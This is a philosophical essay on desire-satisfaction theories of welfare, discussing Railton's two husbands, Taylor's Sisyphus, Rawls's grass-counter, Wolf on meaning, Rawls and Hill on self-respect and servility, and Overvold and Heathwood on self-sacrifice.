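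Treating a desire as an appearance of value gives the desire theorist a richer notion of desire, but it may also support her opponents' case. An appearance can presumably be mistaken, and then something other than the desire must determine whether the thing is good. Her best answer is to extend the comparison with colour. On one theory of colour, a tomato is red *because* it looks red to normal people in good light. Someone who sees it under a green lamp can still be mistaken about its colour. Similarly, a thing might be good for Ann because it would strike her as good under suitable conditions, such as when she is well informed and calm.

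When Hannah longs to serve God, it seems to her that God deserves to be served, and would deserve it even if she didn't care. If all value came from people's desires, this would be an illusion, and the same kind of illusion would affect everything people care about most. A desire theorist about welfare can avoid this conclusion, because her theory only concerns what is good for a person. She can say that a life of worship is good for Hannah because of Hannah's devotion, and have no opinion on whether God deserves worship. But the further she extends her theory from what is good for a person to what is good at all, the more of Hannah's outlook she has to call a mistake.

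### Railton's two husbands

Even a theory that is right about welfare might be bad to live by. Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), considers this problem for moral theories that judge acts by their results. He describes a husband, John, who is praised by a friend for taking excellent care of his wife, Anne. John explains that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. He adds that he is fond of her and gets a lot of satisfaction from helping her. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because although John takes her into account, he seems detached from her and even from his own affection. Railton calls this alienation, which is roughly an estrangement that involves some loss, whether or not anyone notices it.

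Railton's solution starts from an old puzzle about hedonism, that people who aim only at their own happiness often end up less happy than people who care about other things. Railton thinks a hedonist can cope with this by separating the standard for a good life from the way one makes decisions. He gives the example of a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a coach's advice, the player devotes himself to the game and thinks less about the score. He comes to love the game for its own sake and wins more, without deceiving himself or forgetting that he wants to win. Someone Railton calls a sophisticated hedonist can do the same with his friendships. He cares about his friends directly, but he would live differently if he found that these friendships were incompatible with the happiest life open to him.

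Railton applies this to morality with a second husband, Juan. When a friend asks why he does so much for his wife, Linda, Juan says that he loves her and even likes her, and that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him. He doesn't mention the wider world until the friend presses him about needier people. He then replies that the world is better when people can have close relationships like theirs. He would seek a different sort of life if he thought this one was morally indefensible, but he doesn't care for Linda *in order* to improve the world.

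Railton argues that Juan can value Linda for herself even if he would leave her under some conditions. "Contingency is not expendability," he writes, and if it were, hardly anyone could value anything for itself. A parent can't let her commitments to her spouse and to her child both override everything else, yet she can be devoted to each of them for their own sake. For Railton, whether Juan values Linda for herself depends on whether she gives him reasons that don't derive from some other concern of his.

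A desire theorist can also use the example of Juan. His desire for Linda's happiness can stay in the background, as Pettit and Smith describe, while he attends to Linda herself. If the theory is true, it explains why the marriage is good for him, but it doesn't have to be what motivates him to buy her flowers.

This may only move the alienation from the moment of acting to the moment of reflection, rather than remove it. Railton admits that Juan's willingness to step back may involve "a degree of alienation" from Linda, but he doesn't think it spoils the marriage. Some distance can even be part of love, as when a husband notices that he has become overprotective. And a man who refused ever to look at his family from an outside perspective would be cut off from everyone else.

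But how comfortable Juan is when he steps back depends on what he then finds to be good in itself. On Railton's theory, several things are, including knowledge, solidarity and beauty. Juan's marriage is an instance of one of these goods, not a tool for producing it, so on reflection he finds much the same thing he cared about before. Railton rejects the view that happiness is the only good partly because, he suggests, insisting that one abstract goal lies behind all our ends shows an alienation from the particular ends. The same criticism would apply to Juan if satisfaction were the only good he found, though less severely than it applies to hedonism, since Linda's happiness would be part of the satisfaction and not merely its cause.

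Railton's reply also has a drawback, which he openly accepts. The best character a person can have will sometimes lead him to do the wrong thing. Someone who has trained himself to help at once in emergencies will occasionally make matters worse when a moment's thought would have shown him the danger. His act is then wrong, even though he was right to train himself. Suppose Juan is offered a pill that would transfer his love from Linda to a neighbour, with whom he would satisfy more and stronger desires for the rest of his life. Suppose also that nobody else would be affected, because Linda has already decided to leave. If Juan's standard is the most satisfaction over his whole life, he may have good reason to be the sort of man who would refuse the pill. But he must then regard his refusal as the rescuer regards his blunder, as a mistake that comes from a useful habit, and Linda could reasonably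 be saddened to hear that.

Juan faces this only if his aim in life is the greatest satisfaction and he counts the desires the pill would give him. The desire theory of welfare doesn't require him to have that aim, and some versions exclude those desires. He can believe that his marriage has been good for him because he loves Linda, and refuse the pill because he loves her, without thinking he has made a mistake.

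## Meaning in life

Juan finds his marriage both satisfying and worth having. According to premise 4 of the resource charge, something can have one of these qualities without the other, so a person might get everything he wants and still lead a meaningless life. Philosophers have described such people in some detail, though the best-known descriptions come from writers who weren't trying to refute the desire theory.

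### Sisyphus and the grass-counter

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time he reaches the top, it rolls back down. Richard Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, takes this as a picture of a meaningless existence because nothing comes of the work. Making the work easier, by swapping the boulder for a pebble, would not help. But Taylor thinks the work would have a point if Sisyphus rolled up stones that stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple.

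Taylor then changes the story again, so that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. As soon as one stone reaches the top, he longs to start on the next, and he always can. On the desire theory, his life now goes about as well as a life can. But the stones still roll back, and Taylor initially concludes that Sisyphus's life has gained "not the least shred of meaningfulness".

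A desire theorist might discount this desire because the gods implanted it, or because it sounds more like a compulsion than an attraction. Neither reason applies to an example in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. An intelligent man supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee, but the only thing he enjoys is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to other people. But if this is the man's nature and nothing can change it, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

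Some theorists hope that nobody who vividly knew all the alternatives would choose to count grass. As Heathwood points out, it is hard to see why information alone would prevent this choice. The grass counter may have tried music and friendship and not cared for them. Theorists who insist that he would change his mind may be assuming, without noticing, that a well-informed person loses any desire for worthless things. They would then be relying on a standard of worth that doesn't come from desire.

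The alternative is to accept that the man is no worse off for his odd desire, even if other people think he is wasting his life. Heathwood warns that anyone who accepts this may have to deny that there is always a reason to do what would benefit a person. That denial seems unnecessary here, because if a trip to a new park would make the man's week, a neighbour with a car and a free afternoon has some reason to drive him there.

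### Taylor's defence of the contented Sisyphus

Taylor came to think that he had dismissed the contented Sisyphus too quickly. Late in the essay, he returns to the temple and imagines that Sisyphus hates rolling stones but longs to see it finished. After ages of work, Sisyphus finishes the temple and has eternity to look at it, with nothing left to do. Taylor thinks this would be infinitely boring, and that the implanted desire to roll stones gives Sisyphus a far better kind of meaning.

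Taylor adds that human achievements don't last either. He describes a ruined farmhouse whose builders would be deeply sad to see it if they came back. Yet they had no need to ask what the point was while they were building it, because it was their will to do the work. Even the glow-worms in New Zealand's caves, which spend months trapping insects only so that another generation can do the same, are doing what it is their will to do. Taylor concludes that the meaning of life comes from within us.

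His comparison of the two versions of Sisyphus is unfair, though, because they differ in two ways at once.

| | The stones roll back | The stones form a temple |
|---|---|---|
| Sisyphus hates the rolling | The original myth | The builder who ends up bored |
| Sisyphus loves the rolling | The Sisyphus with the implanted desire | A builder who loves his work |

Taylor compares a man who loves pointless work with a man who hates the worthwhile work of building a temple and then has nothing to do. To find out whether the temple matters, we should compare the man who loves pointless work with a builder who loves his work too. Suppose this builder always has another temple to start. Both men are then busy and contented forever and have everything they want. Nearly anyone would still rather be the builder. The bored builder shows that a worthwhile result isn't enough for a meaningful life, but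 not that the result makes no difference.

A subjectivist can reply that readers who would rather be the builder are only expressing their own liking for temples. Readers may also find the grass-counter's life empty because they imagine how bored they would be in his place. This is a good reason to be careful with such cases, but it doesn't fully explain the preference for the builder, because readers can imagine being equally absorbed in either life and still care which one they lead.

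Taylor later changed his mind, and in *The Meaning of Life (III)* he holds that a life has meaning only if it is creative. Sisyphus's life is then meaningless again, and so is the grass-counter's, because neither creates anything. But this standard seems too narrow. A nurse who cares for dying patients for forty years may not create anything, yet few people would call her life meaningless.

### Wiggins on the view from inside

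David Wiggins discussed Taylor's essay in his 1976 lecture "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life". Taylor advises looking at a life from within, where the person's will is engaged. Wiggins objects that a person who does this sees things that seem worth doing independently of her wanting to do them, and doesn't see her own will.

Suppose Vera is compiling a dictionary of a language with nine living speakers. After eleven years she has reached the letter M, and she wonders whether to go on. If she looks for a reason, she will think about the speakers and their songs, which nobody else has written down. Telling her that the dictionary is worth finishing because she wants to finish it wouldn't help, since she has begun to doubt that she does. Wiggins argues that people look for reasons outside their own will and often couldn't carry on without them. If Vera came to believe that the dictionary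 mattered only because she wanted to finish it, she might stop wanting to, and then, by her own belief, it would no longer matter. A theory that denies the independent worth of people's aims can therefore undermine those aims.

Sisyphus doesn't have this problem because the substance in his veins keeps him going. He might not mind finding out about it, just as people still enjoy coffee after they learn about caffeine. But Vera would be shaken to learn that something in the water had caused her devotion to the language, and she would want to check whether the dictionary had been worth the trouble.

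Wiggins's argument doesn't prove that the dictionary has any worth apart from people's desires, because a theory can be discouraging and true. But Vera believes that the language deserves to be saved. A theorist who denies that anything deserves to be saved has to say that her devotion rests on a mistake, and that she is better off not knowing this.

Wiggins thinks people want things because they find them good, and also that things are good because they are such that people want them. These two uses of "because" explain different things. A postbox looks red because it is red, although only creatures with eyes like ours would have the idea of red. Wiggins doesn't conclude that values would exist without human beings, and he leaves room for invention, since the world doesn't dictate one way of living and much depends on what a person commits herself to. A desire theorist could accept a good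 deal of this, but she would have to give up the claim that desire comes before value. Fiona Ellis thinks Wiggins's criticisms are justified and that an adequate alternative may have to move toward God, though she expects him to disagree.

### Wolf on loving what is worthy of love

Susan Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, starts from actions that people do out of love, rather than for their own benefit or out of duty. She visits her brother in hospital, where he is irritable and in pain. She stays up all night making sure that the wings on her daughter's butterfly costume will stand out at a good angle. She doesn't think that these things make her better off or that morality requires them. She believes people can love philosophy, music or a garden in much the same way.

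In her view, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. Vera's work meets these conditions. A colleague who knew the dictionary was important but found the work tedious would lack attraction, and someone who loved the language but never did anything for it would lack engagement. The grass-counter is attracted to his lawns and spends his days on them, but presumably they don't deserve his devotion.

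It is hard to say why they don't. Wolf's critics discuss the difficulty in comments published in the same book as her lectures. The poet and philosopher John Koethe points out that engineers can check whether a building survived an earthquake, but avant-garde painters have no such test and may be deluded about their work. Worth can't simply be success, either. Robert Adams argues that the leader of the failed plot to kill Hitler may have had a highly meaningful life. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt worries that a philosophical account of worth would be elitist and wrongly exclude people such as horse breeders, who can be deeply engaged in what they do.

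The simplest tests of whether something is worth loving don't work well. Meaningful activities are often said to involve something outside oneself, but so does the grass-counter's work. Usefulness isn't a good test either. If an ecologist used his counts to study drought, his work would become useful, but what he loves about it wouldn't change, and chess is worth loving though it is of little use to anyone. A more promising idea is that worthwhile things reward attention, so that a person who spends years on a language or a cello keeps finding more in it, while someone studying a lawn soon finds nothing new. But this test doesn't fit every case, since Wolf's brother can deserve a visit without being interesting.

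Nomy Arpaly, another of the commentators, thinks Wolf doesn't need objective worth. She argues that no normal adult would find a life of gazing at a goldfish fulfilling, so psychology would rule out most of the lives Wolf wants to exclude. People who claim that a pet is all they need usually exaggerate how much it understands, and if someone has a mental disability and caring for a pet does fulfil her, Arpaly sees nothing missing from her life. Her argument is persuasive about ordinary people, but it doesn't explain why normal adults find goldfish unfulfilling. A natural explanation is that a goldfish offers too little to occupy a human life, and that sounds like a judgement of worth.

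Wolf welcomes doubts about whether horse breeding, or even analytic philosophy, deserves so much attention. She thinks a belief in standards is useful partly because it leads people to ask such questions. Her critics do show that people can't be very confident about which activities meet the standards. Koethe's painter is also unsure whether her paintings are any good, but she doesn't conclude that no paintings are.

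### Whether meaning is part of welfare

A desire theorist can accept Wolf's whole account and say that it concerns a value other than well-being. On this view, the grass-counter is doing well but his life lacks meaning, much as a contented thief may be doing well but lacks honesty. Wolf seems to invite this reply, because she separates meaning from both happiness and morality. She also writes that when she struggles to improve an article, she doesn't know or care whether continuing beyond a certain point is best for her.

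But she presents meaning as something we should want for ourselves and for the people we care about, and when we want something for a person's own sake, we usually think it is good for her. Stephen Macedo, who wrote the book's introduction, calls meaning a standard for human well-being. Suppose parents could choose whether their newborn daughter grows up to be a perfectly contented grass-counter or a lexicographer with more frustration. Many would choose the lexicographer, and they would think they were doing it for their daughter.

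This is some evidence that meaning belongs to welfare, but it isn't decisive. Parents also hope their children will be honest, even when lying would make the children better off. A desire theorist can say that parents want their children to have good lives in several senses, and that her theory is about only one of them.

She can also find a place for meaning within welfare, because most people want their lives to have it. Vera wants the dictionary to be worth her effort, not merely to believe that it is, just as the woman in Nozick's tank wanted to write a novel, not merely to feel that she had. If the dictionary is worth the effort, this desire is satisfied and Vera is better off. The grass-counter has never cared whether his counting is worthwhile, so the theory implies that he loses nothing, which isn't hard to accept. This defence works for a theory of welfare, but it depends on whether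 the dictionary is worth the effort, which the theory doesn't determine.

### Preferences about a whole life

Another reply is that desires about a life as a whole can themselves give it meaning. A whole-life theory favours the life a person most wants to lead. It can rank lives differently from a summed theory, which subtracts her frustrations from her satisfactions. Suppose Vera could have managed a hotel instead. The invented figures below include her desire for each kind of life.

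| | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Balance | Vera's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel manager | 150 | 30 | 120 | 2nd |
| Lexicographer | 130 | 50 | 80 | 1st |

A summed theory favours the hotel, while a whole-life theory favours the dictionary. Whole-life preferences can also be about how the parts of a life fit together. Vera wants her years of interviews to end in a book, and that preference connects a dull Tuesday spent sorting index cards with the work before and after it. A summed theory would count that Tuesday the same wherever it came in her life.

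Michael Plant argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that many social scientists hold a whole-life desire theory without realising it. They often ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10, and some think welfare consists in that satisfaction. Philosophers usually regard this as a separate theory, on which a person is well off if she judges that her life is going well. But Plant asks how anyone could judge this except by comparing her life with the one she wants. If there is no other way, the life-satisfaction theory is the same as the whole-life desire theory.

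The philosopher Dan Haybron distinguishes the two theories by treating life satisfaction as a state of mind and desire satisfaction as a state of the world. Plant answers that each theory comes in both forms. Some desire theorists require a person to believe that she is getting what she wants, and some life-satisfaction theorists discount judgements based on false information.

Plant thinks this single theory has an absurd consequence, which he calls automaximisation. If a person's own judgment determines how well her life is going, she can make it go as well as possible by deciding that it does. She can give any reason she likes, even that two is a prime number. Plant says he has done this himself. Sisyphus could do the same without the gods' substance.

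This objection casts doubt on Plant's claim that the theories are identical. He suggests testing the claim by looking for an objection that applies to only one of them, and automaximisation may be such an objection. Perhaps a person can give her life a 10 by deciding to, but Vera can't make herself want the hotel manager's life that way. If verdicts are as hard to change at will as desires, the objection fails against both theories, but if verdicts are easier to change, the theories differ. People can also judge their lives by standards that no longer motivate them. A depressed woman may sincerely rate her life at 8 because she has a kind husband and a good job, yet want none of it. The theories are closely related, but Plant hasn't shown that they are the same.

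His other objection is more serious for a whole-life theory of welfare. Some animals have no desires about their whole lives, so the theory implies that setting a dog on fire would not make it worse off. Theorists could avoid this by measuring welfare as the sum of ordinary satisfactions and using whole-life preferences only to explain meaning. A dog's life would then have no meaning, but nobody thinks that is a misfortune for the dog.

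Even so, a unified life needn't be a meaningful one. Sisyphus has a single desire that organises his whole life, and the grass-counter follows a complete plan of life. If unity were enough, their lives would have more meaning than most people's. Whole-life preferences also change. Plant imagines an old man who was very satisfied with his life as a hard-partying student but now thinks it was going badly. A whole-life theorist has to decide which of his verdicts counts. The old man thinks his later verdict is right because he has learned something since, and he could only have learned it if the student had been wrong about what was worth doing.

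### What a theory of all value would owe

A desire theorist who is also a welfarist can't treat the worth of a life as a separate question from its welfare. If Vera's and the grass-counter's desires are equally strong and equally satisfied, the theorist has to hold that their lives are equally valuable, apart from their effects on others.

Those effects explain a lot. The nine speakers want their language to survive, and their grandchildren may want to learn it, while nobody but the grass-counter wants his totals. Many projects that seem worthwhile satisfy other people's desires too. But this explanation fails if other people want pointless things. Suppose the gods seat a million spectators beside the hill and give them a substance that makes them long to see the stones go up. Sisyphus now satisfies far more desires than Vera ever will, so the theory ranks his work above hers. Yet rolling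 stones is no more worth doing than before, and a million more people are now in much the same condition as Sisyphus.

The theorist must therefore explain why the dictionary is more worthwhile than the stadium without appealing to any worth beyond the satisfaction of desires. She must also explain what becomes of Vera's wish that her work be worth doing whether or not anyone wants it done. If nothing is worth doing in that sense, the wish is frustrated, as it is for nearly everyone who has devoted a life to something, and by the theorist's own standard that is a great loss. If "worth doing" only means "wanted", Vera could make the dictionary more worthwhile by wanting it more, which isn't what she hoped for. The theorist might follow Wiggins and say that a thing is worth doing if it would attract people with suitable sensibilities, but she would then have to explain which sensibilities are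 suitable without first deciding what deserves to attract them.

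## Self-respect

Vera wants her dictionary to be worth finishing, and on most days she is sure it is. Rawls counts this kind of certainty as part of self-respect. According to premise 4 of the resource charge, self-respect requires more than getting what one wants. A desire theorist might answer that self-respect is just one of the things people want.

### Rawls's account

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that self-respect consists of a person's conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry it out, as far as this is in her power. Vera could lose either without the other. She might decide that nobody needs the dictionary, or still think it vital but conclude that she hears the language too poorly to write it.

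Rawls calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good" because other goods are of little use without it. People take no pleasure in plans they think are worthless, and they stop trying when they doubt their abilities. At worst, he writes, "all desire and activity becomes empty and vain". The parties in the original position would therefore accept almost anything to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect. A desire theorist can agree with much of this. Jude gains nothing from a better income if he no longer thinks anything is worth buying or doing. On the desire theory, this is because he has stopped wanting things.

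Rawls says two things support a person's sense of her own worth: activities that use her abilities in an interesting way, and appreciation from people she respects. He denies that this favours the gifted, because each person needs only to belong to at least one group, such as a choir or a football club, whose members value her efforts. The choir may sing badly by a critic's standards. Rawls's conditions can therefore make people confident in their projects whether or not the projects are any good, while Wolf requires that a project deserve a person's devotion.

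A government can influence the circumstances in which people come to respect themselves, but it can't give them convictions or friends. Rawls therefore lists the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. These bases include the liberty to form choirs and churches, and a public life in which citizens don't rank one another's ways of living. Penny (2015), in *Self-Respect in the Just Society*, distinguishes being a free and equal citizen from feeling like one. A constitution can make Vera an equal citizen, but whether she feels like one also depends on how officials and neighbours treat her.

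Rawls's remarks on shame help show how self-respect differs from things people own. People regret the loss of almost anything good, but they feel shame at an injury to their self-respect. Vera will regret losing her car in a flood, but she may be ashamed to discover that she has misheard a vowel for eleven years, because the mistake reflects on an ability that her work requires and that other people value in her. Someone who related to the world only as a consumer would often have reason for regret, but hardly ever for shame.

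### Whether Rawls means one thing by self-respect

Many of Rawls's readers think he uses "self-respect" for two different attitudes, an objection Stark (2012) sets out in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*. When he explains why people need self-respect, he means confidence in the value of their plans, but when he argues that his principles support it, he seems to mean a person's recognition that she is an equal citizen. Having the vote won't convince Vera that the dictionary is worth finishing, and a gardener without the vote may never doubt the worth of his roses. If the critics are right, Rawls's principles secure the recognition of equal citizenship, which people don't need for pursuing their plans, and do little for the confidence that people do need.

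Stark thinks Rawls has a single attitude in mind. She imagines a chef called Marty. If cooking is one of Marty's ends, it seems to follow that he values it, so a conviction that his ends are worthwhile would add nothing. She proposes that self-respect instead concerns a person's contribution to society, which he may or may not value. Marty might cook only to earn a living and care about coaching soccer instead.

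Marty could value his cooking by ranking it above other jobs, by thinking that it suits him, or by thinking that it matters, in the sense that it isn't pointless and has a place in society. Rawls can't require everyone to rank jobs by merit, because he accepts that reasonable people may deny that such a scale exists. Suitability doesn't fit Rawls's arguments either, because low pay and public contempt might well persuade Marty that cooking didn't matter, but not that it didn't suit him. Stark concludes that a self-respecting citizen believes that her contribution matters.

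This explains why Rawls worries about large inequalities of wealth, and why he wants people to get their status from citizenship, which everyone can have equally. But Stark admits that her reading departs significantly from what Rawls wrote. Her reading also doesn't fit Vera's crisis well. Vera has made the dictionary her end and still lies awake wondering whether it is worth doing, and the apathy Rawls describes sounds like an extreme form of her doubt. Stark also concedes that, on her reading, encouraging self-respect in the few people who can contribute almost nothing would mean encouraging a false belief, though she notes that Rawls sets such cases aside by treating citizens as fully cooperating members of society. Yet a man too disabled to contribute can still rightly object when a nurse humiliates him.

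Stark also observes that Rawls introduces self-respect as a means to people's ends but doesn't defend equal liberty and limits on inequality by arguing that people who think less of themselves will achieve less. He treats it as bad in itself for institutions to lead anyone to believe she doesn't matter. This observation bears more directly on the resource charge, because on that view self-respect is more than a means of satisfying desires.

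### Getting what one wants without counting

A person who respects herself believes that her aims and her standing count for something, so that others owe her a reason when they act against her. The critic argues that having her wants met doesn't provide this, because others can give her everything she wants while regarding her as a nuisance or a pet. For example, a town council that dislikes a small religious sect might grant whatever its members ask for, including a hall and a new bus route, to keep them away from public meetings. The members would get what they want, but none of the councillors would think they had any claim to it, and the council would refuse their first inconvenient request.

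The desire theorist can easily answer this example, because the members of the sect presumably want the council to treat them as equals, and that desire remains unsatisfied. To test the theory, the critic needs an example of someone who lacks equal standing and doesn't want it.

Hill (1991) describes a deferential wife in *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career, considering her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him, but she doesn't do it to become happy or in exchange for his deference in other matters. Hill's puzzle is that her attitude seems morally defective, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests,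 nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, also stipulates that her husband doesn't threaten her, that a divorce wouldn't ruin her, and that deference isn't just the best of several bad options. He grants that this is unrealistic, since many women in unequal relationships do face such pressures. But without these stipulations, a critic could attribute the problem to the pressures rather than to the preference itself.

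### Is she well off?

A theorist who counts people's actual desires will probably say that the deferential wife is doing well, because she wants above all to serve her husband and she does. This isn't absurd, since a nun may take a vow of obedience and live a good life, and outsiders have often been wrong about which lives are bearable.

The verdict has stranger consequences when a utilitarian uses it to decide what should happen. Suppose the husband's desire to move to the new city has a strength of 10. If his wife gave her friendships their ordinary weight, her desire to stay would have a strength of 12, and staying would win by 12 to 10. Because she defers to him, her desire to stay shrinks to 2 and she takes on his desire to move at full strength. Moving now wins by 20 to 2. The utilitarian counts the husband's desire twice because his wife gives so little weight to her own.

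That is an objection to adding up satisfactions to decide what to do, not yet to the claim that she is well off. A critic may instead say that her preference is defective and shouldn't count towards her welfare, perhaps because it is alien to her, the product of a sexist upbringing. But as Garnett points out, people acquire most of their fundamental values through upbringing, and she may have reflected on her deference and endorsed it. He argues that no plausible account of a person's true self can exclude deferential attitudes in general. Her preference also need not be adaptive in Elster's sense, since she would choose to serve even if every other option were open.

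One could also say that the wife lacks information. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) returns to the example and describes servility as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either because one is unaware of them or because one values them too little. A theory that counts only informed desires can deal with unawareness. If the wife believed that women have no right to refuse their husbands, and would stop deferring once she learned otherwise, her present preference doesn't show what is good for her. But she may know that she is her husband's equal and not care. To say that she cares too little, a critic needs a standard that doesn't come from her desires.

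Garnett argues that a woman may choose deference autonomously, but that the life she chooses contains less autonomy because another person rules it. He defines deference as a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons, whatever the desires are for. Deference differs from love, since a wife who loves her husband might hide his cigarettes, while a deferential wife fetches them because he wants them. Garnett compares deferential lives to ghost-written books. A desire theorist can accept this description and still ask why living autonomously should be good for someone who would rather not.

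### Well off but wronged

The remaining possibility is that she is well off but something is still wrong. Hill argues that she fails in a duty to herself. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, summarises his view as the claim that failing to value one's moral rights properly violates such a duty. The idea of a duty to oneself is puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains that if people literally owed things to themselves, they would seem to have rights against themselves and the power to cancel those rights, as a lender can cancel a debt. Hill agrees that it sounds absurd to say that people violate their own rights, but he objects to her attitude to the rights she holds against others.

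The wrong may be easier to find in the husband, who accepts her service as his due and arranges their life as though she had no wishes. She agrees to this, and consent often removes a wrong, as when a friend lends someone her car. But a person can give up a claim only if she regards it as hers to give up. The wife has never thought her say in where they live was worth much, so she doesn't waive her claim to it. Her agreement therefore excuses him less than it seems to, even if she enjoys every day of her marriage.

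This is the most convincing of the verdicts, and a desire theorist about welfare can accept it, just as she could say that Farid had no right to take Greta's bicycle, whatever the effect on their welfare. A welfarist can't accept it so easily, because if only welfare matters and the wife has plenty of it, he can object only to side effects, such as what her daughters learn from watching her.

### Self-respect as one more desire

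Desire theorists can point out that the deferential wife is unusual. Nearly everyone wants self-respect, and many people would give up money or comfort for it. The theory therefore implies that self-respect is good for nearly everyone, and explains why losing it hurts so much. On this reply, premise 4 only identifies one of the things most people want most.

The reply is right about why self-respect benefits people, but it can't fully explain what they believe when they have it. Suppose a shop assistant ignores Ines because of her accent. If she respects herself, she thinks he has treated her badly, not merely that he has frustrated her preference for being served. Now suppose she came to think that her standing mattered only because she wanted it to. She would have to accept that if enough assistants like him wore her down until she no longer minded, they would no longer be doing anything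 wrong. If she sincerely accepted that, she might still want other people's deference or admiration, but she would have lost the conviction that makes up self-respect. Wanting the conviction back wouldn't restore it, just as wanting to finish the dictionary couldn't convince Vera that it was worth finishing.

None of this refutes the desire theory of welfare. Its defender can say that self-respect is good for Ines because she wants it. The defender can add that when Ines respects herself, she believes she has a claim to decent treatment, and that this belief is true for reasons unconnected with her wants. The first statement is about what is good for Ines, and the second is about how others should treat her.

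A welfarist has to find those reasons in welfare itself. He can say that everyone's welfare counts equally, so Ines may insist that hers counts as much as the assistant's. This gives her a kind of standing. He can also tell the deferential wife that her desires count as much as equally strong desires of her husband's. But by the time he tells her this, her desire to stay near her friends has a strength of 2. Because the standing he offers belongs to her satisfaction, it shrinks as she learns to want less for herself.

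### Sacrifice

A generous person can look much like a servile one from the outside. They differ partly because the generous person gives up something she regards as hers and as worth having. A theory of welfare should be able to account for her loss, and critics have argued that preference-satisfaction theories can't.

The best-known version of the argument is in Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980). He criticizes the view that a person's interest lies in whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, once she is fully informed. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed, and worse for the person than something else she could have done. But if she acts voluntarily, he argues, she does what she most wants. If she is also fully informed, this view implies that the act is best for her, so it can't be a sacrifice. Acting from duty instead of inclination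 makes no difference, because he uses "want" for anything that motivates a person.

In Overvold's example, a father ends his life so that the insurance money will pay for his four sons' education. He wants this more than anything else, yet it would be grotesque to call it the best outcome for him.

Heathwood (2011) replies in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that the argument works against only one kind of desire theory. A whole-life theory does make sacrifice impossible for an informed person, because she chooses the life she most wants. A summed theory leaves room for sacrifice, because it also counts desires she doesn't have yet.

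Suppose Petra, a marine biologist, learns that her father has had a stroke. She can keep her job and pay for a nursing home, or quit and look after him in a village far from the sea. She knows how each life would go. If she kept her job, she would feel guilty for a year or two, but the guilt would fade and she would come to care about new research and new colleagues.

| | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Balance | Petra's ranking when she decides |
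|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her post | 140 | 50 | 90 | 2nd |
| Looks after her father | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1st |

On the whole-life theory, looking after her father is best for Petra and leaves her no worse off on balance. On the summed theory, it leaves her worse off by 60, and most people would expect someone who gave up a career she loved to be worse off.

Petra can prefer the life with less satisfaction in it even if she vividly foresees everything she will want. According to Heathwood, a person can know what she will want without being moved by it now, as people do when they put off going to the dentist. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in luxury and enjoys it while everyone else is miserable, and she won't care about them. In the other, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and their happiness won't matter to her.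 The first future would satisfy her desires far better, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

A harder case for Heathwood is a sacrifice that is over in one evening. Alice wants to go dancing with her friends but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If, throughout the evening, she wanted to be at the soup kitchen more than she wanted to be dancing, even the summed theory may seem to imply that she had the better night. Heathwood replies that how good the disco would have been for her depends on what she would have wanted while she was there. She might have wanted to dance much more than she did while serving soup, in which case she did make a sacrifice. If she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not clear that she lost anything by volunteering.

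Overvold's remedy is to ignore desires for things that could happen whether or not the person existed, so the father's desire for his sons to finish college wouldn't count towards his interest. Heathwood objects that this leaves out too much, since a parent whose children thrive, or a fan whose team wins, seems to have gained something. The restriction also has trouble with Petra, who may want to look after her father herself, not just for him to be comfortable. That can't happen without her, so Overvold would have to count this desire, and if it is strong enough, his theory again implies that she makes no sacrifice.

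Heathwood's reply is therefore the better one, but it counts the desires that people would have in each life, and that rule ranked Ann's pill above the clean river. Counting only present desires avoids that result but brings back Overvold's problem in Petra's case. A theorist could avoid both results by counting present and later desires alike, but she would then have to count old desires that no longer mean anything to the person who had them.

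The same rule changes what a desire theorist can say about the deferential wife. If she had kept her friends and taken up work of her own, she might have formed strong desires that she now lacks and satisfied many of them. Her life of service could then be worse for her than another life open to her, even though she prefers it. This answer is better than calling her preference defective, because the theorist doesn't have to find a flaw in it. But if service would bring her more satisfaction than independence, the theorist has to recommend service.

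### Darwall on care

Stephen Darwall, who also accepted Overvold's argument, proposes in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) that what is good for a person is what one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. Petra's friend can hope that she keeps her post even as Petra decides to leave it. On Darwall's proposal, what someone who cares about Petra should want for her may differ from what she most wants, so her choice can be a real sacrifice.

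The proposal also fits the case of the deferential wife. A sister who cares about her will probably want her to have friends and opinions of her own, and to think that they matter. The wife's own preferences are a doubtful guide to what is good for her because she cares so little about herself. If the sister is right to want these things for her, self-respect is part of the wife's good even if she never asks for it, and it is a mistake to grant that she is well off and say only that she is wronged.

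Darwall treats care as an attitude to the person herself, which people can have and recognise before they have any theory of welfare. This keeps his account from being circular, as it would be if caring about someone just meant wanting what is good for her. A more serious limitation is that the proposal doesn't determine what one should want for someone. The husband may sincerely believe that a woman is happiest when she serves, and want that for his wife out of love. The sister needs an argument that he is wrong, and appealing to care doesn't supply one. She also has to listen when the wife says she is happy, because ignoring her would repeat the husband's mistake.

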